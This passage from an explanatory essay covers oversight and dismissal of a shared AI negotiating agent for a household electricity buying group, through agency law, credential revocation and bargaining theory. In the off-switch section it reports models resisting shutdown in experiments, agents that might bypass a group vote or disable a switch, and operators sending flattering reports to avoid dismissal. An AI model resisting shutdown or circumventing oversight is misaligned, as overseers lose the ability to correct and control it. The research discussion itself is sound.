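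**A randomly chosen panel** gives a few households a reason to pay attention. The group could pay 25 of them to study the agent's record for an evening and let any 13 suspend it. If 60% of all the households would favour suspension after studying the record, and the panel members judge independently, the chance that at least 13 agree is:

the sum, from *k* = 13 to 25, of C(25, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(25 − *k*) ≈ 85%

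If 80% of the group would favour suspending the agent, the chance that a randomly selected panel suspends it is above 99.9%. If only 40% would, the panel still suspends the agent about 15% of the time, which is a good reason to let the panel suspend but not dismiss. Random selection also prevents enthusiasts from volunteering for the panel, although some of those chosen will decline.

Such a panel must be able to use its formal power in practice. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts held in Valencia in March 2026. They argue that people who oversee an agent need the practical ability to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, authority to act and procedures to follow. A panel that sees only the agent's final recommendation would lack that information, since the problem might be that a sub-agent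 rejected an offer days earlier. Jenkins and colleagues leave open who should have authority to suspend or revoke approval of an agent.

**Triggers tied to measured harm** suspend the agent when a specified event occurs. For example, its power to sign could stop if it recommends a price more than 5% above a published benchmark, or if a supplier's copy of a message differs from the agent's. Similarly, voters can sign a petition to recall a British MP only after one of several listed events. A trigger catches only the harms someone thought to list, and an agent could recommend prices just under the 5% limit. Someone other than the firm that runs the agent should take the measurements.

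The group should use expiry and triggers as the basic protection, because they work even when no one is watching, and use the panel to catch unforeseen problems. The petition can stay as a last resort, with a threshold of about 5%.

### What the law says about ending authority

A principal who has promised not to revoke an agent's authority can usually still revoke it, because the law separates the power to revoke from the right to do so. If the households hire a firm to run the agent for a year and dismiss the firm after two months, it loses its actual authority as soon as it has notice, but it may be able to claim damages for breach of contract. This division is sensible because money can compensate the firm for a lost fee, while forcing the households to keep a representative they distrust would put all their later contracts at risk.

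The exception is a power given as security, which protects an interest of the person who holds it. In *Hunt v. Rousmanier's Administrators* (1823), Rousmanier borrowed money from Hunt and gave him a power to sell Rousmanier's shares in two ships if the loan went unpaid. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Rousmanier could not have revoked such a power during his lifetime, but that it ended when he died because Hunt had no ownership interest in the ships. Under the modern American rule, such a power normally survives the death of the person who gave it.

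In the buying group, a firm might lend the households $20,000 for a deposit and take a power to collect repayment from their accounts. That power could survive the firm's dismissal as negotiator. The firm's interest in earning its commission would not make its power to negotiate irrevocable, because almost every paid agent has that interest. The group should read any clause that calls the agent's authority irrevocable and avoid borrowing from the firm that negotiates for it.

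Ending actual authority does not automatically end apparent authority. In the English case *Drew v. Nunn* (1879), a husband let a tradesman believe his wife could buy goods on his credit. He then became insane, which ended her actual authority, but the tradesman did not know and kept supplying her. After the husband recovered, the court made him pay for the goods.

A supplier that hasn't been told that the electricity agent was dismissed might hold the households to a contract the agent signs the next day. The trustees should therefore notify every supplier directly rather than rely on the agent to do it.

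### When only one coprincipal revokes

A cooperative is a single principal, so a dissatisfied member can only leave or vote to dismiss the agent. If the 1,000 households are instead coprincipals, the American Law Institute's rules do not settle whether one household can revoke the agent's authority alone.

The effect of one household's revocation should depend on what the households authorized. If each household authorized the agent to sign a separate supply contract for its own home, the revocation ends the agent's authority for that home but not for the other 999. If the households authorized only a single joint act, such as selling a solar array that they all own, the agent can no longer complete the sale on behalf of every owner.

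In the English case *Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council v. Monk* (1992), the House of Lords held that one of two joint tenants could end a periodic tenancy by giving notice without the other's consent. The judges reasoned that such a tenancy continues from one period to the next only while both tenants want it to. If a court applied this reasoning to an agent shared by 1,000 households, one household might be able to end the agent's authority for all of them.

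The mandate should treat one household's revocation as that household's withdrawal from the group, and it should set a minimum group size. If a supplier quoted a price for at least 900 accounts, the agent should lose its power to sign that offer when fewer than 900 households remain. The agent should have to check the number immediately before signing. A household that leaves after the signature remains bound by the contract.

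### Following a revocation to the last sub-agent

Suppose the trustees vote to dismiss the agent at noon. They cancel its digital mandate, and the issuer stops renewing its credentials. But the negotiating agent and the wind specialist it appointed may hold credentials of their own, issued at 11:59. A supplier that checks only their signatures and expiry dates will continue to accept them.

Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft published by the Decentralized Identity Foundation, call this gap revocation lag. They argue that a system should check the current state of a mandate before each act, not just at the start of a session. Even then, a revocation and a request may be in transit at the same time, and the request may arrive first. They also use the term "ghost execution" for an agent that keeps acting on valid credentials after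 its purpose has ended. For example, a sub-agent might still be buying price forecasts after the group has chosen its contract.

The number of acts an agent could still perform after a revocation is at most:

exposure = *r* × (*L* + *d*)

Here *r* is the rate of action, *L* is the life of a newly issued credential and *d* is the delay before the revocation stops the issuer from renewing it. If the delay is negligible, cutting the life of credentials from an hour to a minute reduces the exposure from an agent that performs two acts a second from 7,200 acts to 120, or by over 98%. A delay of 30 seconds would raise the 120 to 180. If ten sub-agents each act at that rate with their own credentials, the total is ten times as large.

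The formula counts acts but does not weight them by their consequences. Seven thousand price requests might do no harm, while one signature could commit the group for two years. Ordinary requests can use credentials that last a minute, but a supplier should check the mandate's current status before accepting a signature. It should also check every link in the chain, so that cancelling the shared agent's mandate stops the wind specialist as well.

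If the status service is offline, the supplier must decide whether to accept the act. Bucci and colleagues say it should refuse by default, except in cases such as emergencies, where stopping may do more harm than continuing. An electricity negotiation can usually wait. They also warn that a person may become too ill or too hard to reach to revoke a mandate. A group has a similar problem if its trustees resign and nobody else can call a vote, so the mandate should name a substitute or end when the trustees' positions become vacant.

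Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation, under which a platform could refuse an agent that ignores a revocation. This would give firms a commercial reason to make dismissal work.

### Completed, promised and pending acts

Revocation applies to the future. The group needs to know what the agent had already done at noon, and what it can still stop:

| State of the act | Example | What the group can do |
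|---|---|---|
| Completed | The agent paid $1,500 for forecasts and sent meter readings to a supplier | Ask for a refund or for deletion of the data; it cannot make the supplier forget what it has read |
| Promised | The agent signed a two-year contract that starts next month | Perform it, negotiate a release, pay an exit fee or use a legal cooling-off period if one applies |
| Pending | The agent made an offer that the supplier has not accepted | Withdraw the offer before the supplier accepts |

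Dismissing the agent does not automatically withdraw a pending offer. In *Byrne v. Van Tienhoven* (1880), a firm in Cardiff posted an offer of tinplate to buyers in New York on 1 October and posted a withdrawal on 8 October. The buyers received the offer on 11 October and accepted it by telegram the same day. The withdrawal arrived on 20 October, which the court held was too late. The trustees should therefore send each supplier two messages, one saying that the agent no longer has authority and another withdrawing its open offers.

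Stopping an agent immediately can also do harm. If the agent has moved 600 households to a new supplier and the trustees switch it off, the other 400 may be left without the group price. The mandate should give a caretaker, such as the trustees or a second firm, authority to complete steps when leaving them half-finished would be worse. The caretaker should also keep the records and cancel scheduled payments, but have no power to make new deals.

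*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency off switches and rollbacks, which restore a system to an earlier state, might not work for AI agents, mainly because agents act quickly, use sub-agents and do some things that cannot be undone. A rollback could restore the buying group's database, but it could not cancel a contract that the supplier has already accepted. The best protection is to delay irreversible acts, for example by making each signature take effect 24 hours after the trustees approve it, if the supplier agrees.

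### Whether the agent has a reason to accept dismissal

A capable agent might try to avoid dismissal because it cannot get the households a contract after they switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of when an agent would have a reason to let itself be switched off.

A robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a human. The robot wants what is best for her but does not know *U*. It has three choices:

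- It can act at once, bypassing her control.
- It can propose the action and wait, in which case she either allows it or switches the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth zero.

If she knows *U* and always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. She allows the action when it is good for her and stops it when it is bad, which is also the robot's goal. If the robot assigns some probability to each case, it strictly prefers to wait.

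Suppose the agent thinks a contract has a 70% chance of saving an average household $100 and a 30% chance of costing it $150. Signing at once is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150, or $25. If the households always judge correctly, waiting for their decision is worth $70, because they would stop the contract if it would lose them money.

### What changes when the signal is a group vote

People make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. In their model of imperfect judgement, a person is less likely to make a mistake when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², it has a reason to wait when:

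*s* > |*μ*| × *c* ÷ *σ*²

Here *s* measures how strongly the person's approval rises with the action's value, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain or the person is a better judge. If it is certain about *U*, it never gains by waiting for someone who might be wrong. But a robot that is too uncertain is not very useful, because it has little idea what to propose.

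Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any pattern of mistakes, which makes their version easier to apply to a vote. For the same contract, the value of waiting is:

70 × (chance the group allows a good contract) − 45 × (chance it fails to stop a bad one)

The agent compares this with the $25 from signing at once:

| How the group decides | Allows a good contract | Stops a bad contract | Value of waiting |
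|---|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 100% | 100% | $70 |
| Correctly 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | $47 |
| Correctly 60% of the time | 60% | 60% | $24 |
| By tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | $12.50 |
| By a petition that always fails | 100% | 0% | $25 |

The agent has a reason to wait only if the group is right more than about 61% of the time. The last row describes the 30% petition when only 90 households are paying attention. That petition never stops a contract, good or bad, so the agent learns nothing when it fails, and waiting for it is no better than signing. A better dismissal rule would therefore protect the households directly and give a cooperative agent more reason to respect the rule.

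A vote causes a problem that the original game does not have, because 1,000 people may have no single *U*. The night tariff would save the group $12,000 in total but cost 600 households money. An agent that adds up dollars would treat those households' votes to stop it as a mistake, and might look for a way around the vote. Its goal therefore has to include respect for the group's decision, even when that lowers the total.

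### Criticism of the off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their game, which is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. An electricity agent could easily have other sources, such as the households' emails and meter readings.

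Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two more reasons why an AI might not defer. The AI might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent that treats its goal as settled will count human intervention as a loss, whatever the goal is. It accepts that the argument fails for an agent that is uncertain about its goal, with good reason, and correctly understands that the goal comes from people. "Get the lowest price" is therefore a riskier instruction than "find out what the households want and get that".

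Private information can also give an agent a reason not to defer, even to a perfectly rational person. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) imagine someone who wants to delete files and knows whether her operating system is old or new. Only the AI knows which system the deletion code suits. All four combinations of system and code are equally likely. Running matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Running old code on the new system has a payoff of −1, while running new code on the old system crashes the computer and has a payoff of −5.

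If the AI always asks, the person should allow the code on the new system and refuse it on the old one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Similarly, the buying group's agent knows the offers, while the households know their own plans. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information never lowers the expected payoff but can make the best strategy less deferential, so telling households more may not lead the agent to defer to them more.

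In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) is more optimistic. He argues that a request to shut down is itself evidence that continuing may be harmful, so an agent that cares about what people want should become more willing to stop. But he is mainly concerned with catastrophes, and a petition about an electricity tariff is weaker evidence of harm, particularly if a rival supplier paid for it.

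Thorstad also examines an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining either how or why to shut down eliminated resistance in the three models they tested.

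The models may just have been trying to finish their assigned task, and newer models have since replaced the three that resisted. The results are weak evidence of a general drive to survive, as Thorstad argues, but they show that the wording of a dismissal matters. The trustees should tell the agent which acts to stop, how to stop them, and that the dismissal takes priority over getting a contract.

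Designers could try to change the agent's goals. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers giving an AI the main goal of being switched off, so that a system powerful enough to escape control would use its power to shut itself down. He doubts that this is safe as it stands, because the AI might do great damage first or create other systems to make sure it stayed off. In the buying group, such an agent might sign a terrible contract to get itself dismissed. Another method trains agents to have no preference between running for a short time and a long time. Thorstad objects that such agents give up useful work when continuing would be better.

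The firm that runs the agent may also resist dismissal to keep its fee. It might delay a notice, make the cancellation page hard to find or have the agent send households a flattering report just before a renewal vote. The trustees should hold the keys that cancel the mandate, and the contract should require the firm to shut down every sub-agent and hand over the records before it receives its final payment.

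## How the right to withdraw changes bargaining

The supplier knows that the households can dismiss their agent or change its instructions during the talks. This can weaken the group, because the supplier may wait for the households to drop a demand it dislikes.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described how a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to make concessions, as long as the other side can see that he has given it up. The bargainer might send an agent whose instructions are hard to change, or one with its own reasons to hold out. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten a lawsuit over a car accident more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in future cases.

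### A demand the group can take back

Suppose a contract would create a surplus of $100,000, which is the gap between the most the households would pay and the least the supplier would accept. If both sides could bargain freely, they would split it equally. But the households tell their agent to demand $70,000 of the surplus and accept nothing less.

If the supplier accepts, it keeps 30. If it refuses, the households withdraw the instruction with probability *p*, and the two sides then split the surplus equally. Otherwise the talks end and nobody gets anything. Refusing is therefore worth 50*p* to the supplier, so it accepts when:

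30 ≥ 50*p*, or *p* ≤ 0.6

A group that is less likely to revoke can demand more. The supplier will accept a demand of up to 100 − 50*p*, which is 90 if *p* is 0.2 and 55 if *p* is 0.9. A group that makes a demand and then backs down too easily does worse than one that never made it. At *p* = 0.7, the supplier refuses any demand above 65, and the households then get 35 on average instead of 50.

By this logic, the 30% petition is a bargaining asset because it always fails, with only 90 households paying attention. The supplier would therefore expect the agent's demand to stand, whatever the members thought of it.

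The same slowness hurts the households when the demand is a mistake. Suppose the organisers misjudged the supplier's costs and the surplus is actually 60. No supplier would give up 70, so the households get their half, 30, only if they withdraw the instruction. On average they get 30*p*, which is 18 if *p* is 0.6 and nothing if they never withdraw it.

Let *q* be the chance that the surplus is only 60. With *p* at 0.6, demanding 70 is better than bargaining freely if:

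70(1 − *q*) + 18*q* > 50(1 − *q*) + 30*q*, or *q* < 0.625

For a group that never backs down, the limit is 0.4. Both groups get 70 when the demand is sound, so the one that can correct its mistakes is better off. In theory, the households should be as ready to back down as they can be without tempting the supplier to refuse, but nobody knows *p* that precisely. If the supplier thinks *p* is 0.8 and it is really 0.2, the supplier refuses, and four times out of five both sides end up with nothing.

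### Whether the supplier can see the instruction

The demand works only if the supplier believes it. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) studies games in which people send agents to play for them and everyone knows the agents' contracts. It shows that every Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, can become the game's only equilibrium under a strict definition that rules out empty threats. For example, the households could publish a contract that pays the firm running their agent only if the group gets at least 70. The firm would then lose nothing by turning down an offer of 60.

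Any division of the full 100 is Pareto-optimal, though, including one that gives the supplier 70, so the theorem does not favour the households. If both sides order their agents to demand 70, there is no deal.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked what happens when outsiders cannot see the contract. A group could then announce a tough instruction and secretly give a softer one, so the supplier has no reason to believe the announcement. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only his own strategy. Katz argued that hidden contracts leave the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged if everyone knows that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating an agent. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. When they do, terms that a principal adopts only to motivate the agent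 or share risk may also commit the agent as a side effect.

Sometimes the supplier can see that the group has hired an agent but can't see the agent's instructions. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which a seller can keep $5 and offer a buyer $1, or keep $1 and offer $5. If the buyer refuses, both get nothing. A buyer who bargains in person accepts the $1. But if he pays to hire an agent, the seller may reason that nobody would pay for an agent just to accept $1, so this agent must have orders to refuse it. The seller then offers $5.

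Koçkesen and Ok find this more plausible than the other equilibrium, in which the buyer doesn't hire anyone. Their reasoning is much weaker for an AI agent. The agent is cheap, and 1,000 households need one anyway because they cannot all negotiate in person, so the supplier learns little from their decision to hire it.

A digital mandate could solve the problem by letting the supplier read the agent's limits, but it could also reveal too much. If the token shows a limit of 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, the supplier knows the agent can pay 25. The visible mandate should therefore contain the price the group intends to hold out for, while the trustees keep the authority to go higher. The supplier will still wonder whether the trustees have already approved a higher price.

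### Secret changes to the agent's contract

A tough contract works by making the agent refuse an offer that the households would rather accept. If the supplier makes that offer anyway, the households and the firm behind the agent can both gain by changing the contract, and a supplier that foresees this will ignore the original contract. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) explains that a contract therefore has no strategic effect if the parties can renegotiate it without friction. Several kinds of friction can preserve some of the effect.

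Private information is one thing that can keep a commitment from being renegotiated away. In an example from *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988), an established firm signs a contract with its workers that commits it to high output, hoping to keep a rival out of the market. If the rival enters anyway, the firm and its workers would both prefer to cut output. When they have the same information, they will agree to do so, and the contract does not deter the rival. But if one side knows something the other does not, they may be unable to agree on a cut, so the threat of high output remains credible. Dewatripont points out that such ignorance usually makes the parties to a contract worse off, but here it can help them.

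Gerratana and Koçkesen show that a contract can still commit someone, even if it can be renegotiated, when the other party to it cannot see the offers he receives. Suppose a buyer gains 3 from a generous offer, 1 from a stingy one and nothing from refusing. He signs a contract to pay a third party, who cannot see the offers, a fee of 1 if he accepts an offer and nothing if he refuses. After the fee, a stingy offer is worth nothing to him, so he loses nothing by refusing it. If he received a stingy offer, he and the third party would both gain by cutting the fee to one-half so that he accepted. But the third party suspects that the offer was really generous and that the buyer just wants a discount, and so insists on the full fee. The seller therefore has to make the generous offer, and the buyer keeps 2. In another of their examples, the contract provides no commitment even though the third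 party cannot see the offers.

The buying group would lose this kind of commitment if suppliers sent copies of every offer to the trustees. The agent could then prove that an offer was stingy, and the trustees could safely change the agent's contract. The group should collect the copies anyway, because it has other ways to bargain hard but few other ways to catch an agent that misreports offers.

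Delay is the friction most like slow revocation. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* considers a seller whose intermediary can interrupt talks with a buyer to renegotiate its own contract. Because renegotiating takes time, the original contract still partly commits the seller, and sellers always gain from using an intermediary if everyone is patient enough. A group keeps little of this commitment if its trustees can approve a new instruction by phone in ten minutes, and more if it must hold a two-week ballot.

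The timing of the change also matters. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* studies two competing firms whose owners can revise their managers' contracts until the contracts become common knowledge at the start of the game. The contracts keep their strategic value, so the households could revise their demand freely before the talks begin. But one possible outcome is then that the two firms maximize their joint profit. Two electricity suppliers might use visible contracts for their own agents to keep prices up.

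*Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) models principals who announce contracts publicly and can then change them in secret. Whether the announcement still has an effect depends on how one agent's action changes the other agent's best response, and on whether the rival's action directly helps or hurts the principal. Caillaud and colleagues find that the possibility of renegotiation is crucial for commitment in their model. Because the two agents act at the same time and have private information, the model fits two buying groups competing for the same cheap power better than it fits one group facing one supplier.

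### Suppliers that spend money in advance

A signed electricity contract survives the agent's dismissal, but a supplier may have to spend money before anyone signs. Suppose it must invest 40 in power for the households and will earn 50 if the deal goes ahead, for a profit of 10. If the households revoke first, it loses the whole investment. With *r* as the probability of revocation, the supplier invests only if:

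50(1 − *r*) ≥ 40, or *r* ≤ 0.2

A group with a 30% chance of revoking would never get this offer, although the deal would have gone through seven times out of ten.

A notice period gives the supplier time to limit its losses. If a month's warning lets it resell the power for 25, it expects 50(1 − *r*) + 25*r*, and it can tolerate a 40% chance of revocation instead of 20%. But a distrusted agent may then stay in place for another month. The group should therefore be able to suspend the agent's authority to sign at once, and give notice only to suppliers that have started spending.

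The households could instead pay a deposit that the supplier keeps if they revoke. Without a notice period, the smallest deposit that persuades the supplier to invest is:

*d* = 50 − 10 ÷ *r*, when *r* is above 0.2

This is about 17 if *r* is 0.3 and 30 if *r* is 0.5. A deposit is cheap for a group that expects to keep its word. If the supplier thinks the chance of revocation is 50% but it is really 5%, a deposit of 30 costs the households only 1.5 on average. A deposit is also harder to undo than a promise between the households and their own agent, because the supplier has the money and the households can't get it back by changing their agent's contract. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* draws this contrast between contracts, which the parties can undo by renegotiating when it suits them both, and investments such as new equipment.

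Making the mandate partly irrevocable is less reliable, since the households could usually still revoke it and pay damages. In the first example, withdrawing the demand after a refusal is worth 50 to the households, so damages below 50 would not stop them. Damages above 50 might also fail, because the firm could waive them in return for part of the 50.

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes contracts for automated negotiators that either side can leave by paying a penalty. The larger the penalty, the stronger the commitment. A party that wants to leave may wait, hoping that the other will leave first and pay. Even so, these contracts can make both sides better off and allow deals that neither would sign if the contract were fully binding.

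The two numerical examples call for different precautions. A supplier that refuses to give up 70 hopes the households will soften their demand, because it then gets 50, whereas it gets nothing if they walk away. Its refusal is rewarded if the households can send a more accommodating agent the next day, but not if they can only stop the talks. The supplier that invests 40, however, loses that money when the households stop. The group could keep an immediate right to halt the agent, require a two-week wait before softening its demand, and offer a deposit only to a supplier that has to invest first.

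### Bargaining when members must approve the deal

The households can also bargain hard by keeping the final decision for themselves. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which negotiators reach a tentative agreement with each other and then each needs approval at home. Putnam calls the agreements that would win a yes-or-no vote at home a side's win-set, and a deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap.

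A large win-set makes a deal more likely, but it also lets the other side push for concessions, so a small one can be an advantage. During talks over the Panama Canal in the 1970s, American negotiators warned Panama that any treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators, the two-thirds of the Senate needed to ratify it.

Suppose the surplus is again 100. Of the 1,000 households, 400 would approve any contract that gives the group at least 50, another 200 want at least 55, and the remaining 400 want at least 65. The agent needs 55 if a simple majority of all members can approve the contract, and 65 if approval takes two-thirds. A supplier willing to give up 80 might therefore offer ten more under the two-thirds rule. But if the supplier's managers will not go above 60, the majority rule allows a deal and the two-thirds rule prevents one.

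The advantage of ratification over an irrevocable instruction is that the member households don't have to commit before they know what the supplier will offer. The disadvantage falls on the supplier, which must hold its price open during the vote and may see the households reject a deal that their agent negotiated in good faith. Putnam calls such a rejection involuntary defection, to distinguish it from deliberately breaking a promise. A supplier that has experienced this once will probably charge the group more next time, or ask for a deposit.

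Negotiators also have a reason to exaggerate how hard their members are to please. AI could make that bluff harder to sustain. If a supplier could buy enough data to predict the households' votes, it might know their win-set better than their own agent does, and offer exactly 55.

### When part of the group can leave

Members can also use the threat of withdrawal against each other. Suppose the households form three blocs. A bloc negotiating alone would save nothing, any two together could save 60, and all three could save 80 (again invented, in thousands of dollars). The blocs save the most by staying together. But if they split the 80 equally, each gets about 26.7, so any two get a total of about 53.3 and could get 60 by leaving together.

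No other division solves the problem. Let the blocs' shares be *a*, *b* and *c*. To keep every pair in the group, the shares must satisfy:

*a* + *b* ≥ 60, *a* + *c* ≥ 60 and *b* + *c* ≥ 60

Adding these together gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 180, so the group must save at least 90. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on by leaving. The core is empty if the group saves 80, but not if it saves 100, because an equal division then gives each pair about 66.7.

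A group with an empty core is unreliable as well as quarrelsome. If two blocs leave and take 30 each, the third can offer one of them 35 to switch and keep 25 for itself. The bloc left behind can then make its own offer. A supplier that quotes a price for 1,000 accounts therefore cannot know how many it will get, and it might encourage a split by quietly approaching two of the blocs.

An exit fee can keep the group together. If each departing bloc pays *f*, a pair that leaves keeps 60 − 2*f*. A fee of 3.4 is enough to make the equal division of 80 stable, because a pair would then get 53.2 by leaving, slightly less than the 53.3 it gets by staying.

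A higher fee mostly helps whoever controls how the savings are divided. At a fee of 10, a departing pair keeps only 40, so two blocs could vote themselves 40 each and give the third nothing. The third could not break up this arrangement, because neither of the others would gain by leaving with it. The fee should therefore be no higher than the group needs to stay together, and the group should fix the rule for dividing the savings before anyone becomes liable for the fee.

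A lock-in period prevents households from leaving for a limited time. This lets the agent promise a supplier 1,000 accounts, and it stops a bloc of households from demanding a larger share by threatening to leave on the day of signing. It does the most harm to households whose circumstances change, such as a family that will move in a year, and to those enrolled because they didn't opt out. The lock-in should begin only after the second chance to opt out, when households know the price, and it should end if the supplier's offer expires.

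### What members tell their own agents

Members may also mislead the agent that works for them. If each household has a personal representative, it might exaggerate its demands to get a better result. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, asks when a person does best by being honest with his own agent. The answer depends on this difference:

gain from misreporting = (value of the best act that any report would produce) − (value of the act that the honest report produces)

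Dube calls this quantity the agent's within-range regret. If it is zero, the agent already does the best it can for an honest principal. The formula is close to a definition, but it shows that the principal's honesty depends on the agent's loyalty, not its skill. A useless agent that always makes the same bid still gives its principal no reason to lie, because no report would change the bid.

Dube derives from this a three-way conflict for safety limits on agents. If a limit keeps an honest report from producing the best act, but some other report would still produce it, then honesty is no longer the best policy. For example, if a household's representative automatically trims every demand to seem reasonable, the household will learn to demand more.

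Dube tested this in July 2026 with 25 language models that bid for a client in an auction where the winner pays its own bid. The one rival bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. The best bid is half the item's value to the client, and 17 of the models followed that rule exactly, up to the highest useful bid of 300. Without telling the models, Dube then applied a soft cap that counted only 40% of any amount above 40.

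Suppose the item is worth 200. If the client says so, the model bids 100 and the cap reduces this to 64. The client's expected profit is (200 − 64) × 64 ÷ 300, or about 29.0. If he claims it is worth 380, the model bids 190, which the cap reduces to 100, and his expected profit rises to 33.3. The client had a reason to exaggerate with all 25 models. On average, the most profitable claim was between 1.2 and 1.8 times the true value, depending on the model.

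The best remedy was to have the model choose from a list of permitted bids, so that it took the limit into account before deciding. This removed the incentive to exaggerate for four of the five models Dube tried it on, but GPT-4o kept choosing too high a bid. A hard cap of 40 also made honesty the best strategy for all 25 models, but it cost the client an average of 16.2 per auction. For the buying group, this suggests telling the representatives which contracts they may support, instead of weakening their demands afterwards.

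The experiment shows that people would benefit from lying, but it doesn't show that they would lie. Dube designed the cap, so it may not resemble a real model's safety training. The main theorem also assumes that the other agents' behaviour stays fixed. Dube leaves bargaining as an open problem, which is a serious gap here because uncooperative agents had more influence in the simulated budget debates.

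Even honest members may tell their agents too little. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people who each decide how much to reveal to an AI representative. The representative fills the gaps with a default view of what people want, and the group adopts the average of the two representatives' positions. Revealing more takes effort, and revealing everything is infinitely costly. Each person minimizes:

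(distance between the decision and what he wants)² + cost of revealing

Suppose the default is 30% wind power and both households want 60%. Chen and colleagues' simulations use the cost function −ln(1 − share revealed). With that function and distances in units of ten percentage points, each household reveals two-thirds of the change it wants, relying partly on the other to argue for more wind power. Each representative then asks for 50%, so the group gets 50% instead of the 60% both households want.

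Now suppose one household wants 60% and the other wants none. Each reveals eight-ninths to stop the other from moving the decision further from its own preference. The group chooses 30%, the same compromise the two would have reached in person. They would also have got 30% if neither had told its representative anything, because their efforts offset each other.

Chen and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. Nobody reveals everything, and people who disagree reveal more than people who agree. Using representatives never brings the decision closer to what the two members want overall than taking part directly would. It may bring the decision closer to what one member wants if the other's representative understates its case. Representatives can still be worthwhile when taking part in person is enough of a burden. In both wind examples, that burden would have to exceed about 2.1 or 2.2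 per household, in the same units.

The model covers only two people and one issue, and the people can hold back information but not lie. Free-riding would probably be much worse in the buying group. If the same formula applied to 1,000 households with equal influence, even a household that wanted 60% wind power would gain too little from its first bit of effort to justify making it. No household would reveal anything, and the model's default would determine the contract.

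Neither paper reports observations of how people treat their agents. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest as a question for future research. In the meantime, asking households about the current offers would also help here, especially if each household sees what its representative will assume if it does not reply.

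## How the agent answers to the people it binds

Suppose the agent signs a contract, and the households then find a $40 connection charge on their first bill. They will want to know whether the agent noticed the charge, why it accepted it and who will pay. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the people or body to whom the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* notes that these consequences can be positive as well as negative.

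Software cannot owe anyone an explanation, so the actor in the buying group is the operator, the firm that runs the agent. The group could divide the steps like this:

| Step | Who performs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The operator hands over the agent's records, and suppliers send their own copies | The supplier's offer listed the charge on page 9 |
| Questioning | A panel of households, which must take up any household's complaint | Why did the agent not mention the charge in its summary? |
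| Judgement | The panel, or an arbitrator if the operator disputes its finding | The agent should have reported the charge before anyone signed |
| Consequences | The trustees, who control the fee and the mandate | The operator loses part of its fee |

The trustees approved the contract themselves, so they should not judge whether approving it was a mistake.

The agent's record of its messages makes the first step easier. Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but Kolt cautions that this text may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The panel should therefore check the agent's explanation against the messages it sent. Kolt also suggests a presumption of disloyalty, under which an AI agent would have to show how its actions served the user. The households could then require the operator to explain a strange choice without first proving that it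 took a commission.

### Control by the threat of dismissal

Economists have studied how much control people get from the power to dismiss a representative. Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, assumed that a self-interested officeholder will not automatically do what constituents want. Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, considered voters who see only results and cannot tell laziness from bad luck, so they set a standard and remove anyone who misses it. Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, summarized the idea as making office just valuable enough that the threat of losing it keeps the politician from misbehaving too badly.

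The officeholder makes the effort if:

*c* ≤ *δ* × (*K* − *L*)

Here *c* is the cost of meeting the standard, *K* is the future value of keeping the job, *L* is the future value of losing it, and *δ* is a number below 1 that discounts the future.

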